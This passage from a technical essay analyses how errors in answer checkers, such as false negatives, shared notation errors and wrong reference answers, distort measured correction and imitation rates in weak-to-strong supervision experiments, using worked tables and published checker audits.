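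Biology was an extreme case because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler's mathematics questions are closer to ordinary conditions. On those questions, the second judge had a $J$ of 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the judge's verdicts put it 3.8 points lower. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a small true gain, an error of that size could determine whether the student appears to have improved on its supervisor.

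## Errors shared by supervisor and student, and the count of imitated mistakes

The formulas for the measured correction rate assume that the checker's errors on the two models are independent, but training may make them correlated. The student learns from text that the supervisor wrote, so it may pick up the supervisor's notation along with its answers. If the reference is 0.5 and both models write 1/2, an exact-match checker rejects both. Researchers would then record a supervisor mistake that the student imitated, although both models were right.

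When the checker's errors on the two models' answers are independent, wrongly rejecting a supervisor answer usually produces a false correction, but in this example it produces a false imitation. So the same checker can make a student look better or worse at avoiding its supervisor's mistakes, depending on how similarly the two models write.

### How the two verdicts become linked

A deterministic checker gives identical answers the same verdict, so it matters how often the student reproduces the form of the supervisor's answers. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher using only the student's output on tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Overlapping word sequences were an unreliable clue, but the students' preferred grammatical patterns (sequences of parts of speech) mimicked those of their teachers. *Incentivizing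 Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a closer case, in which a strong student kept its weak teacher's structured way of setting out a solution but corrected the teacher's calculations.

The first finding concerns grammar and the second a single solution, so we can't infer from either how often students copy the notation of a final answer. This probably depends on the task. Whole numbers can be written in few ways. In an extreme case, a supervisor that never puts its final answer in a LaTeX box could teach its student to omit the box too, and a checker that requires one would reject every answer from both models.

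### The 1,000 questions with shared errors

In the worked example, a supervisor is right on 600 of 1,000 questions and the student is right on 540 of those. The checker has $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.10$ on both models. The imitation rate also depends on the student's answers to the other 400 questions. Suppose it corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes, repeats 160 and gives a different wrong answer to 120. The true rates are then $c = 0.30$, $m = 0.40$ and $d = 0.30$.

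The table compares two extreme cases. With independent errors, the checker judges each answer separately. With fully shared errors, it gives both models the same verdict whenever they give the same answer, right or wrong. In both cases, verdicts on different answers are independent. A question counts as an imitated mistake if both models give the same answer and the checker rejects it both times. The table assumes for now that the comparison between the two models' answers makes no errors.

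| True outcome | Questions | Supervisor rejected | Corrected (independent) | Imitated (independent) | Corrected (shared) | Imitated (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 54.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 54.0 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 60 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 120 | 117.6 | 105.8 | 0 | 105.8 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 160 | 156.8 | 3.1 | 153.7 | 0 | 156.8 |
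| Both wrong, different answers | 120 | 117.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 452.0 | 160.0 | 159.1 | 108.3 | 210.8 |
| **Measured rate** | | | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The first row accounts for most of the difference between independent and shared errors. In that row, the checker wrongly rejects 54 of the 540 supervisor answers. If errors are independent, it accepts the student's answer, which is also correct, on 90% of those 54 questions and rejects it on the other 10%, creating 48.6 false corrections and 5.4 false imitations. If errors are shared, it rejects all 54 student answers, creating 54 false imitations.

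The repeated mistakes slightly increase the number of questions that move from corrections to imitations when verdicts are shared. With independent verdicts, the checker accepts 2% of the student's copies as correct, whereas with shared verdicts it rejects every copy of an answer it rejected from the supervisor. Altogether, about 52 questions move. The remaining 133 apparent supervisor mistakes count as different wrong answers in both cases.

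Real experiments probably fall between the extremes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the checker's verdicts on the two models when they give the same answer, so $\rho = 0$ means independent errors and $\rho = 1$ means fully shared errors. The next table adds an intermediate case and a supervisor with 90% accuracy, and keeps the true rates at 0.30 and 0.40.

| $\rho$ | Correction, $s = 0.60$ | Imitation, $s = 0.60$ | Correction, $s = 0.90$ | Imitation, $s = 0.90$ |
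|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With the weaker supervisor and $\rho = 0.5$, both measured rates are nearly right, but only because the errors cancel. With the stronger supervisor, the same student appears to correct either 54% or 14% of mistakes. This is a serious problem for comparing training methods. A new method that only stopped the student from copying its supervisor's notation could raise the measured correction rate and lower the measured imitation rate without changing the substance of any answer. Accuracy and PGR would not reveal this, because they don't depend on $\rho$.

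For a checker with no false positives, we can also see how dependence changes the direction of the bias. Suppose that both models are right and the checker has rejected the supervisor's answer. It then accepts the student's with probability $(1-\beta)(1-\rho)$. Putting this into the earlier derivation, false negatives raise the measured correction rate exactly when

$$s\,r\,(1-\beta)(1-\rho) > c.$$

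With $c = 0.30$, $r = 0.90$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the measured rate is too high if $\rho$ is below 0.38 for the 60% supervisor, or below 0.59 for the 90% supervisor. If errors are fully shared, the left side is zero, so false negatives always lower the measured rate.

The imitation rate under fully shared errors has an equally simple form. With no false positives,

$$m' = (1-\varphi)\,m + \varphi\,r,$$

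where $\varphi$ is again the share of the supervisor's apparent mistakes that were really correct. A student that retains more of the supervisor's correct answers therefore appears to imitate more mistakes. Even a student that answered every question correctly would have a measured imitation rate of 0.13 under the 60% supervisor and 0.48 under the 90% one, using the worked example's checker.

### Wrong reference answers

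A wrong reference answer can make the checker misjudge both the supervisor and the student, even if the two models write quite differently. In one case from *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each answered 1800 in all 20 of their responses. The checker marked all 60 responses incorrect because the reference answer was based on a mistaken time of 11 AM. If the smallest model had supervised the largest, this question would have counted as an imitated mistake.

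*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these "benchmark errors" from "grader errors", in which the reference is right but the evaluator fails to recognise a correct answer. Better handling of notation can fix only grader errors. A model judge that follows a wrong reference will still reject correct answers from both models.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that systematic reference errors affect all models equally and so leave rankings intact. This can hold for accuracy even when it fails for correction and imitation. Suppose a random 5% of the references in the worked example are wrong and the checker is otherwise perfect. If no model answer matches a wrong reference, the supervisor's measured accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and the student's from 0.66 to 0.627. Their order and PGR are unchanged.

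The supervisor appears to make 430 mistakes, but 30 of these are correct answers marked wrong because the reference answers are wrong. The student gave the same correct answer on 27 of those 30, which raises the count of imitated mistakes from 160 to 187. Wrong references also cause 6 of the student's 120 corrections to be marked wrong. The measured correction rate is therefore 0.27 and the measured imitation rate is 0.43. If the supervisor were 90% accurate, the same 5% of wrong references would give a measured correction rate of 0.20 and a measured imitation rate of 0.56.

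A different distortion occurs when the supervisor's answer and the reference answer contain the same mistake. The checker accepts the supervisor's answer and rejects the student's correct one, so a real correction looks like a failure of retention. This is a plausible risk when a language model wrote the references. A check of the ERI benchmark for a similar pattern, smaller models outscoring frontier models, found it less than 0.1% of the time.

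### Persistent errors in labour statistics

Labour economists have faced the same question about dependence, and their work shows how much the assumption can affect the results. Poterba and Summers assumed that a person's classification errors are independent from month to month.

They tested this assumption by supposing that half the population had twice the average error rate and the other half made no errors. This raised their adjusted count of monthly transitions from 5.20 million to 5.59 million. When they instead attributed all the errors to a fifth of the population, the count rose to 6.66 million, still far below the recorded 12.60 million. They considered these results suggestive but not definitive because they had tried only one form of dependence.

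Poterba and Summers's adjustment also produced negative numbers of men aged 25 to 59 moving between employment and being outside the labour force. They thought correlated errors might be responsible, although their own allowance for such errors did not remove the negative flows.

Wrongly assuming independence has a similar effect in the weak-to-strong example. If errors are fully shared but researchers correct for them with the independent-error matrices, they estimate that the student was right on 607 of the 600 questions that the supervisor answered correctly, which is impossible. Their adjusted correction rate is 0.13, which is further from the true value of 0.30 than the raw rate of 0.24.

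In *Rotation group bias and the persistence of misclassification errors*, Feng, Hu and Sun (2022) later developed a model in which survey errors may persist because people's answers depend on their previous answers as well as their true status. Someone who misreports their status one month may repeat the answer the next. In *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics*, Feng, Hu and Sun (2025) estimated movement between statuses while allowing for persistent errors and concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the recorded data understate true mobility.

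Their model also lets true job status depend on more than the previous month's status, which the usual assumption rules out, so the reversal cannot be attributed to persistent errors alone. The weak-to-strong calculation varies only the dependence between the checker's errors, and the direction of the bias still reverses. In the 60% example, exactly one of the two models is right on 180 questions. The checker reports 267 such questions if its errors are independent and 164 if they are fully shared.

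### Comparing two model answers

An imitation count also depends on the comparison between the two models' answers, which has its own errors.

String matching misses repeated mistakes written in different notation. For example, if the reference is 3, it would not match the supervisor's $2\sqrt{2}$ with the student's $\sqrt{8}$. Missing a fifth of the 160 repeated mistakes would reduce the imitation rate from 0.40 to 0.32, even if every comparison with the reference were correct. String matching would also count every false imitation that comes from copied notation, because the two strings are identical.

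A lenient model judge can make the opposite error. If the reference is tuberculosis, the supervisor answers "bacterial pneumonia" and the student answers "viral pneumonia", the judge might treat both as pneumonia and count an imitation. Merging 15% of the 120 different wrong answers this way would raise the imitation rate to 0.445. Errors in comparing the models' answers do not change the correction rate, because they only move questions between $m$ and $d$.

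Numerical tolerances also create a logical problem, because equivalence under them is not transitive. NVIDIA's *equivalence match* documentation describes a checker that accepts numbers within a stated relative and absolute tolerance of each other. With an absolute tolerance of 0.05 and no relative tolerance, the checker treats 2.00 as equivalent to 2.04, and 2.04 as equivalent to 2.08, but it does not treat 2.00 as equivalent to 2.08 because they differ by 0.08.

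If the reference is 2.00, the supervisor's answer is 2.08 and the student's is 2.04, the student's answer counts as both a correction of the supervisor's mistake and a repetition of it. The shares of the three outcomes then don't add up to one unless researchers decide which comparison takes priority. The worked example compares the student's answer with the reference first and checks for imitation only if the answer is rejected, so it would count this question as a correction.

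Swapping the two model answers causes a different contradiction, in which the supervisor's 2.04 is correct and the student's 2.08 is wrong, although the checker counts them as the same answer. A very small tolerance makes such cases rare, but tasks with rounded measurements may need a larger one.

### Copying and coincidence

Even a perfect comparison of answers cannot show why two models gave the same wrong answer. The student may have learned the mistake from its supervisor, or it may have made it anyway.

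Models often make the same mistakes even when neither has trained the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, which had four options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Some of the models were closely related, but almost every pair agreed more often than chance.

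The rate of shared errors varies greatly between tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures all come from multiple-choice tests, which may contain one especially tempting wrong option. Free-form questions have no list of options, so random guesses would almost never match. Still, common slips such as dropping a minus sign can lead separate models to the same wrong number.

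Wrong references also make correct answers look like shared mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the reference was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considered these questions exceptional.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, their agreement is weaker evidence of an error in the reference if there are fewer models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in an image-understanding test on which two or three models unanimously disagreed with the reference. It treats them only as candidates for correction, because pairs of those models chose the same wrong option on 64–74% of the questions both got wrong. A weak-to-strong experiment may have only two models to compare,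 so agreement between them can't settle whether the reference is wrong.

The ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment provides a baseline for coincidental matches. It is a copy of the student that never saw the supervisor's labels, so it cannot have learned the supervisor's mistakes from them. Suppose it is wrong on 170 of the 400 questions that the supervisor missed and gives the supervisor's answer on 60 of those 170, or 35%. The student in the worked example gives the supervisor's answer on 160 of its 280 failures, or 57%. The difference of 22 percentage points is better evidence of copying than the student's 57% alone.

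Checker errors can also distort this comparison. If only the student has picked up the supervisor's notation, it will have more false imitations than the ceiling model, and the difference between the two will overstate how many mistakes the student copied.

### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similar two models' errors are before weak-to-strong training. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ the expected agreement, the similarity is

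$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}.$$

A value of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a value of one means complete agreement.

An older measure, error consistency, has the same form but counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Goel and colleagues count agreement on the answers themselves. For multiple-choice questions, $A$ is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own output probabilities. The expected agreement is

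$$E = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,q,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The term $q$ is the chance that two random wrong choices coincide, averaged over the questions. With four options it is one third. They call the measure CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement.

Their weak-to-strong experiments paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion on 15 language tasks taken from Burns and colleagues. They measured each pair's similarity before the student trained on the supervisor's labels. They then calculated how much the student's accuracy improved from its initial level, whereas PGR compares the student with the supervisor.

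Students gained more on tasks where their initial errors were less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. It remained statistically significant, but the gap evidently explains much of the original relationship. They also removed three weaker supervisors after seeing negative gains on some tasks, so the result may not extend to supervisors much worse than their students. They acknowledge that the correlation does not establish causation.

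To find out where the gains came from, they divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. The table gives the trained student's accuracy in each group.

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

The bottom row contains the supervisor's mistakes. Average accuracies imply that about half are in each column, which gives a correction rate of roughly 0.4. The student corrected most of the mistakes that the ceiling model could avoid and few of the others. Even the 12% may be largely due to chance, since training on a different half of the data changed about 11% of predictions.

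The upper right-hand cell covers questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the student's 42% accuracy there to knowledge gained from the supervisor. A student that follows its supervisor can therefore gain knowledge as well as copy mistakes.

These experiments used two-option tasks, which don't require comparing notation, but wrong labels can still affect the result. Consider two models with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.79 that are both right or both wrong on 75% of questions, which gives an error consistency of 0.30. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, each wrong label reverses whether each model is marked right or wrong, so the 75% does not change. But the measured accuracies fall to 0.70 and 0.73, which lowers the expected agreement and raises the error consistency to 0.39. The same wrong labels shrink any measured gain by a fifth.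 Differences in label quality between tasks would therefore produce some negative correlation between similarity and gain on their own, though it is unclear how much they contributed here.

For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues propose a simpler version of their similarity measure. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models' answers match exactly, and expected agreement is the product of their accuracies, because independent wrong answers would almost never match. In the 60% example, the models give the same answer on 700 of 1,000 questions. Expected agreement is $0.60 \times 0.66 = 0.396$, and the similarity is 0.50.

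Using the checker's measured accuracies of 0.548 and 0.601 instead would raise the similarity to 0.55 without any change in the models' answers. Exact matching would lower the similarity from 0.50 to 0.39 if a tenth of the 700 shared answers differed in notation. Goel and colleagues restricted their own experiments to tasks with fixed options because existing measures for free text are sensitive to syntax and style.

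## Tests of exact-match and symbolic checkers

The size of these distortions depends on how often real checkers err. Researchers have tested rule-based checkers in two ways, which measure different quantities.

One way to test a checker is to rewrite a reference answer without changing its meaning and see whether the checker still accepts it. If the reference is 1/3 and the rewrite is 12/36, any rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to label the answer by hand. Rewrites that do change the meaning test for false positives. These tests take little effort, and their labels are close to certain. They also isolate the comparison step from errors in the reference, since even a wrong reference is equivalent to a rewrite that preserves its meaning. But the tester decides which rewrites to include and how many of each, so a checker that rejects half of the equivalent rewrites might reject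 hardly any of the correct answers that models write.

The other way is to collect answers from models and have people or a stronger model label them. This captures the notation that models use, so it can estimate $\beta$ for a particular model and set of questions. But the labels may be wrong, and the result depends on which answers the researchers label. A random sample of all answers gives both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Labelling only the rejected answers finds false negatives faster, but it gives $\varphi$ instead of $\beta$.

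### Rewrites of the reference answer

Xin used rewrites to test four checkers. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Its default configuration reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker cleans up both strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

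The test used 4,990 reference answers. Xin created 2,000 of them because some forms are rare in the source datasets (sets and intervals are only 0.1% of answers). Applying 43 kinds of rewrite to the reference answers produced 307,420 verdicts. The table covers the rewrites that preserve meaning. Its last column adds back the rewrites outside a checker's stated scope, using Xin's separate counts.

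| Checker | Accepted, of rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the percentages are based on different numbers of rewrites, from 22,953 to 31,266. When the checkers are compared on the same inputs, the spread is slightly wider and the string comparison no longer scores highest. The last column is more relevant to a weak-to-strong experiment, where a correct answer that the checker rejects is counted as wrong whether or not the checker's documentation says it should be accepted.

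The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it sometimes crashed, timed out or otherwise returned no verdict, as it did for every unreduced fraction. The string comparison always returned a verdict, and it rejected those fractions. But if an experiment scores missing verdicts as incorrect, the two checkers agree on more than 99% of the equivalent rewrites.

The two Math-Verify configurations, by contrast, disagreed on 49.9% of them, so naming the library is not enough to identify the checker. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer and a model's answer described the same family of linear functions in different words. The Math-Verify library rejected the model's answer, but `math_verify.py`, a script in the training framework verl, accepted it.

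Many of the failures come from trivial formatting differences. For example, both Math-Verify configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures and 74.1% of the other's. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless string handling, which is easy to fix, and that earlier explanations overemphasized the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

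The mix of rewrites explains part of this result. About half of the equivalent rewrites (15,704) changed only whitespace or punctuation. The default configuration rejected these and the rewritten sets at similar rates, 37.2% and 37.5%, but sets accounted for 3.8% of its failures because there were only 634 of them. On a test made up largely of sets and intervals, parsing could easily be the larger problem.

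For the same reason, researchers cannot use any of these percentages as $\beta$ in the formula for the correction rate. Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain the rewrites in equal proportions, but also calls the results a lower bound on the false negatives found in real outputs, citing the figure of about 38% from *TinyV*. This does not follow, because the plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of the rewrites it is supposed to handle, which is more than 38%. The *TinyV* figure is also a share of rejected answers, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

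The rewrites show which notation habits are risky. A student could easily learn from its supervisor's labels to put a full stop after the answer, and this habit would then produce false imitations.

### Accepting 10,001 for 10,000

Xin also tested whether the checkers would accept whole numbers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected every such answer. The cascade rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more.

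The cause is its numerical tolerance. The cascade accepts an answer $x$ for a reference $y$ if

$$|x-y| \le 10^{-4}\,|y|.$$

For a reference of 9,999, the cascade permits an error of up to 0.9999, so an answer that is off by one fails. For a reference of 10,000, it permits an error of up to 1, so 10,001 passes. For 250,000, it accepts anything within 25. A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded measurements, but in counting problems it accepts wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

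Suppose the reference is 10,000. The next table shows how an experiment would record four pairs of answers.

| Supervisor | Student | What happened | What the experiment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 10,000 | Student corrected a mistake | Both correct |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | Student repeated a mistake | Both correct |
| 9,000 | 10,001 | Student made a different mistake | Student corrected a mistake |
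| 10,000 | 10,001 | Student lost a correct answer | Both correct |

The overall false positive rate in this test, 16.0%, is just the proportion of large references in the sample, because $\alpha$ for off-by-one answers is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The checker's errors are also not independent across the two models, because both receive the same wrong verdict whenever they make the same slip.

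The effect on a whole experiment may still be small. In the running example, the supervisor makes 400 mistakes and the student corrects 120. If 20 of those mistakes were off by one on large references and the student corrected 12 of them, the experiment would record 108 corrections of 380 mistakes, a rate of 0.28 instead of 0.30. The rate would be further off on a test made up of counting problems with large answers. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly would remove the problem, while tightening the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ would only raise the threshold to one million.

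### Error rates on real answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three rule-based checkers on model answers. The test drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with two human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference, so the test does not count cases where the checker rejected a correct answer because the reference was wrong.

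The paper reports recall, which equals $1-\beta$. The table gives the corresponding $\beta$ for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The paper's headline figure of 86% average recall fits only the verl checker, while the other two average 92% and 93%. Math-Verify had a much lower $\beta$ here (5–12%) than on Xin's rewrites (20% even in its better configuration). This would be expected if models rarely write the forms that were common in Xin's test, although the two tests may have configured the library differently.

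The rules rejected correct answers, including 45° where the reference was $\pi/4$, and a product of four factors divided by 24 where the reference used binomial coefficient notation. Both answers differ from their references in more than punctuation, and recognising the first as correct requires knowing that the question asked for an angle.

Precision was about 99% or higher throughout, but $\alpha$ also depends on how many answers were wrong. The paper does not report that number directly, though another of its experiments allows a rough estimate. That experiment tested model judges only on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and it included a random-guessing baseline. Random guessing accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the baseline's precision approximates the share of those answers that were correct. That precision ranged from 7% to 24% across the four datasets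 and averaged 17%.

These figures are noisy estimates of $\varphi$. On Skywork-OR1, the guesser's precision was 18%. Together with Math-Verify's $\beta$ of 12%, this implies that the model was right on roughly 64% of questions. With a precision of 98.8%, $\alpha$ would then be about 2%, which matches the value assumed in the worked example with 1,000 questions.

Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives among 500 answers to MATH problems, which also allows an estimate of $\beta$ and $\varphi$. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores 52% on the same benchmark elsewhere in their paper. If the checker accepted about 260 of the 500 answers here too, about 312 were correct, which gives a $\beta$ of about 17% and a $\varphi$ of 52/240, or 22%. The checker accepted none of the roughly 188 incorrect answers, but this is statistically compatible with an $\alpha$ of up to about 1.6%.

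In one reported false negative, an exact-match rule rejected the answer 0.028672 for a reference of 448/15625, but a numerical comparison accepted it. A symbolic checker would therefore probably have had a lower $\beta$ on these answers.

### Stronger models and harder questions

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that checkers have lower recall for more capable models. This affects the correction rate as well as PGR. If recall is also lower for a student than for its supervisor, $\beta_S$ is larger than $\beta_W$.

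This difference lowers the measured correction rate compared with a checker that has either the higher or the lower $\beta$ on both models. The rate is lower than in the first case because a smaller $\beta_W$ leaves fewer spurious errors for the student to appear to correct, and lower than in the second because a larger $\beta_S$ marks more of the student's correct answers wrong. Suppose there are no false positives, checker errors are independent, and the student again corrects 30% of mistakes and retains 90% of correct answers.

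| $\beta_W$ | $\beta_S$ | Measured rate, $s=0.60$ | Measured rate, $s=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 8% | 8% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 4% | 8% | 0.31 | 0.42 |

All of these rates are still above the true value of 0.30. The gap between the two models' false negative rates offsets part of the inflation, but far from all of it when the supervisor is strong.

The paper attributes the lower recall on capable models' answers to these models solving harder questions, which have more complicated answers. If this is right, the student's $\beta$ varies across questions. It should be highest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, because those tend to be hard. These are also the only questions on which a real correction can occur.

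The Qwen-Math checker's results give an idea of the size of this effect. Its $\beta$ was 5% on MATH and 14% on the harder Skywork-OR1. Suppose $\beta$ were 5% for both models on questions the supervisor got right, and 14% for the student on questions the supervisor got wrong. Under the 60% supervisor, the student's average $\beta$ would be only about 7%, but the measured correction rate would be 0.30, compared with 0.32 if $\beta$ were 5% throughout. The measured rate would equal the true rate only because the hidden corrections happen to offset the false ones. Under the 90% supervisor, the measured rate would still be 0.44.

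It is unclear how far the finding applies to a typical weak-to-strong pair. The more capable models in the comparison were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 32-billion-parameter counterpart, and the weaker ones were Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes. The two groups differed in how they had learned to reason, and perhaps in how they write answers, whereas a student and a supervisor from one family might differ only in size. Researchers could separate the effects of question difficulty and answer style by comparing the checker's $\beta$ on the questions that both models answered correctly.

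### Audits of rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues tested Prime Verifier, a checker that many training pipelines use, on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They found that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. They counted a rejection as a false negative only if two language models re-examined the answer and both judged it correct.

Xu and colleagues read 200 of the supposed false negatives themselves and disagreed with only one, which suggests that the count includes few wrong answers. Their check does not show how many correct answers the two models missed, and since both models had to agree, the true share of false negatives could be higher.

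The most common cause of checker errors was natural language in the model's answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. In Xin's test, whitespace and punctuation were the main causes, but that test rewrote mathematical expressions, so it would have contained few answers phrased in words.

Audits of this kind estimate $\varphi$, so their results go directly into the formula for $c'$. With $c = 0.30$, $r = 0.90$, $\alpha_S = 0$ and $\beta_S = 0.10$, the *TinyV* figure gives

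$$c' = 0.90\,\big[0.615 \times 0.30 + 0.385 \times 0.90\big] = 0.48.$$

A student that never corrected a mistake ($c = 0$) would still have a measured correction rate of 0.31.

A second estimate comes from a dataset that Shao and colleagues built to contain only wrong answers. They collected answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently got wrong and used them as deliberately incorrect training labels. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4% of these answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi mention this figure in their survey.

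Zhu and Kang first checked 20 random examples of supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They used Math-Verify to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and GPT-5 to check for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed. They read samples of 100 to find GPT-5's errors and revised its instructions until a new sample contained none. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

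This procedure suited their purpose of obtaining labels that were definitely wrong. If GPT-5 Pro listed an invalid answer by mistake, the only harm was an unnecessary deletion. However, the 16.4% includes any such deletions, which inflate it as an estimate of $\varphi$. On the other hand, if the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the procedure missed some correct answers.

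Cai and colleagues provide a third estimate. While training a small model, they sent a sample of the answers rejected by their rule-based checker to the model judge from *TinyV*. The judge accepted 23% of these answers in one run and 27% in another. Any wrong answers it accepted inflate these figures.

The next table shows the measured correction rate that each estimate implies when the true rate is 0.30, again with $r = 0.90$, $\alpha_S = 0$ and $\beta_S = 0.10$.

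| Estimate of $\varphi$ | Value | Measured rate, independent errors | Measured rate, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 38.5% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Cai and colleagues, two runs | 23% and 27% | 0.39 and 0.42 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Zhu and Kang | 16.4% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Some evidence suggests that a checker's errors on different answers to the same question are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin that found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight answers from one model to the same question. The question's difficulty may explain part of this correlation. The *TinyV* training runs also suggest that errors cluster by question. The rule-based checker found no correct answer among eight attempts on 50% of the questions, while the language models found none on only 35%. Evidently, taking more samples does not always produce a correct answer that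 the rules accept. Both results concern repeated answers from one model, so the correlation between a student and its supervisor could be weaker.

None of these values of $\varphi$ carries over to a supervisor with a different accuracy. The *TinyV* figure comes from a model that was probably right about 86% of the time. With the same $\beta$ of roughly 10%, a supervisor that is right 60% of the time has a $\varphi$ of 13%, and the measured correction rate falls from 0.48 to 0.34. Researchers using a published figure should convert it to $\beta$ first, though they would still be assuming that the two models' correct answers are equally hard to recognise.

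Correct labels mistaken for wrong ones may already have misled researchers about what models can learn from wrong labels. Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely incorrect labels brought a model within 5% of one trained on correct labels on 500 MATH problems. After removing the labels that were in fact correct, Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9%, and the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Weak-to-strong experiments can be misread in a similar way if some of the supervisor's mistakes that a student seems to overcome were correct answers.

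### Incomplete and wrong references

Zhu and Kang would have had to remove some answers even with better rules for comparing expressions. In 9.0% of the original data, the reference was incomplete because it recorded only one of several valid answers.

An incomplete reference can bias the correction rate in either direction. Suppose either 6 or 10 is a correct answer to a problem, but the reference lists only 6. If the supervisor answers 10 and the student answers 6, the student appears to have corrected a mistake. If both answer 10, the student appears to have repeated one. Adding 10 to the reference fixes both cases.

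Outright errors in the reference are much more common in some fields. Zhu and Kang also examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and together they found errors in 372 examples, or 62%. Gupta and Joshi list lower figures from other work, including wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

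An error rate as high as BIRD's could make measured correction rates meaningless. In the running example with a 60% supervisor, the true correction rate is 0.30 and the true imitation rate is 0.40. If 62% of the references were wrong at random and no model's answer matched a wrong reference, the measured correction rate would be 0.06 and the measured imitation rate would be 0.64. This is probably an extreme case for database queries, since a faulty reference query can still return the right result.

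### Short answers outside mathematics

Rules work less well on short answers to factual and scientific questions, because no common algebra can show that two names, descriptions or quantities with units are equivalent. A rule that compares text will not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" unless somebody has programmed the conversion.

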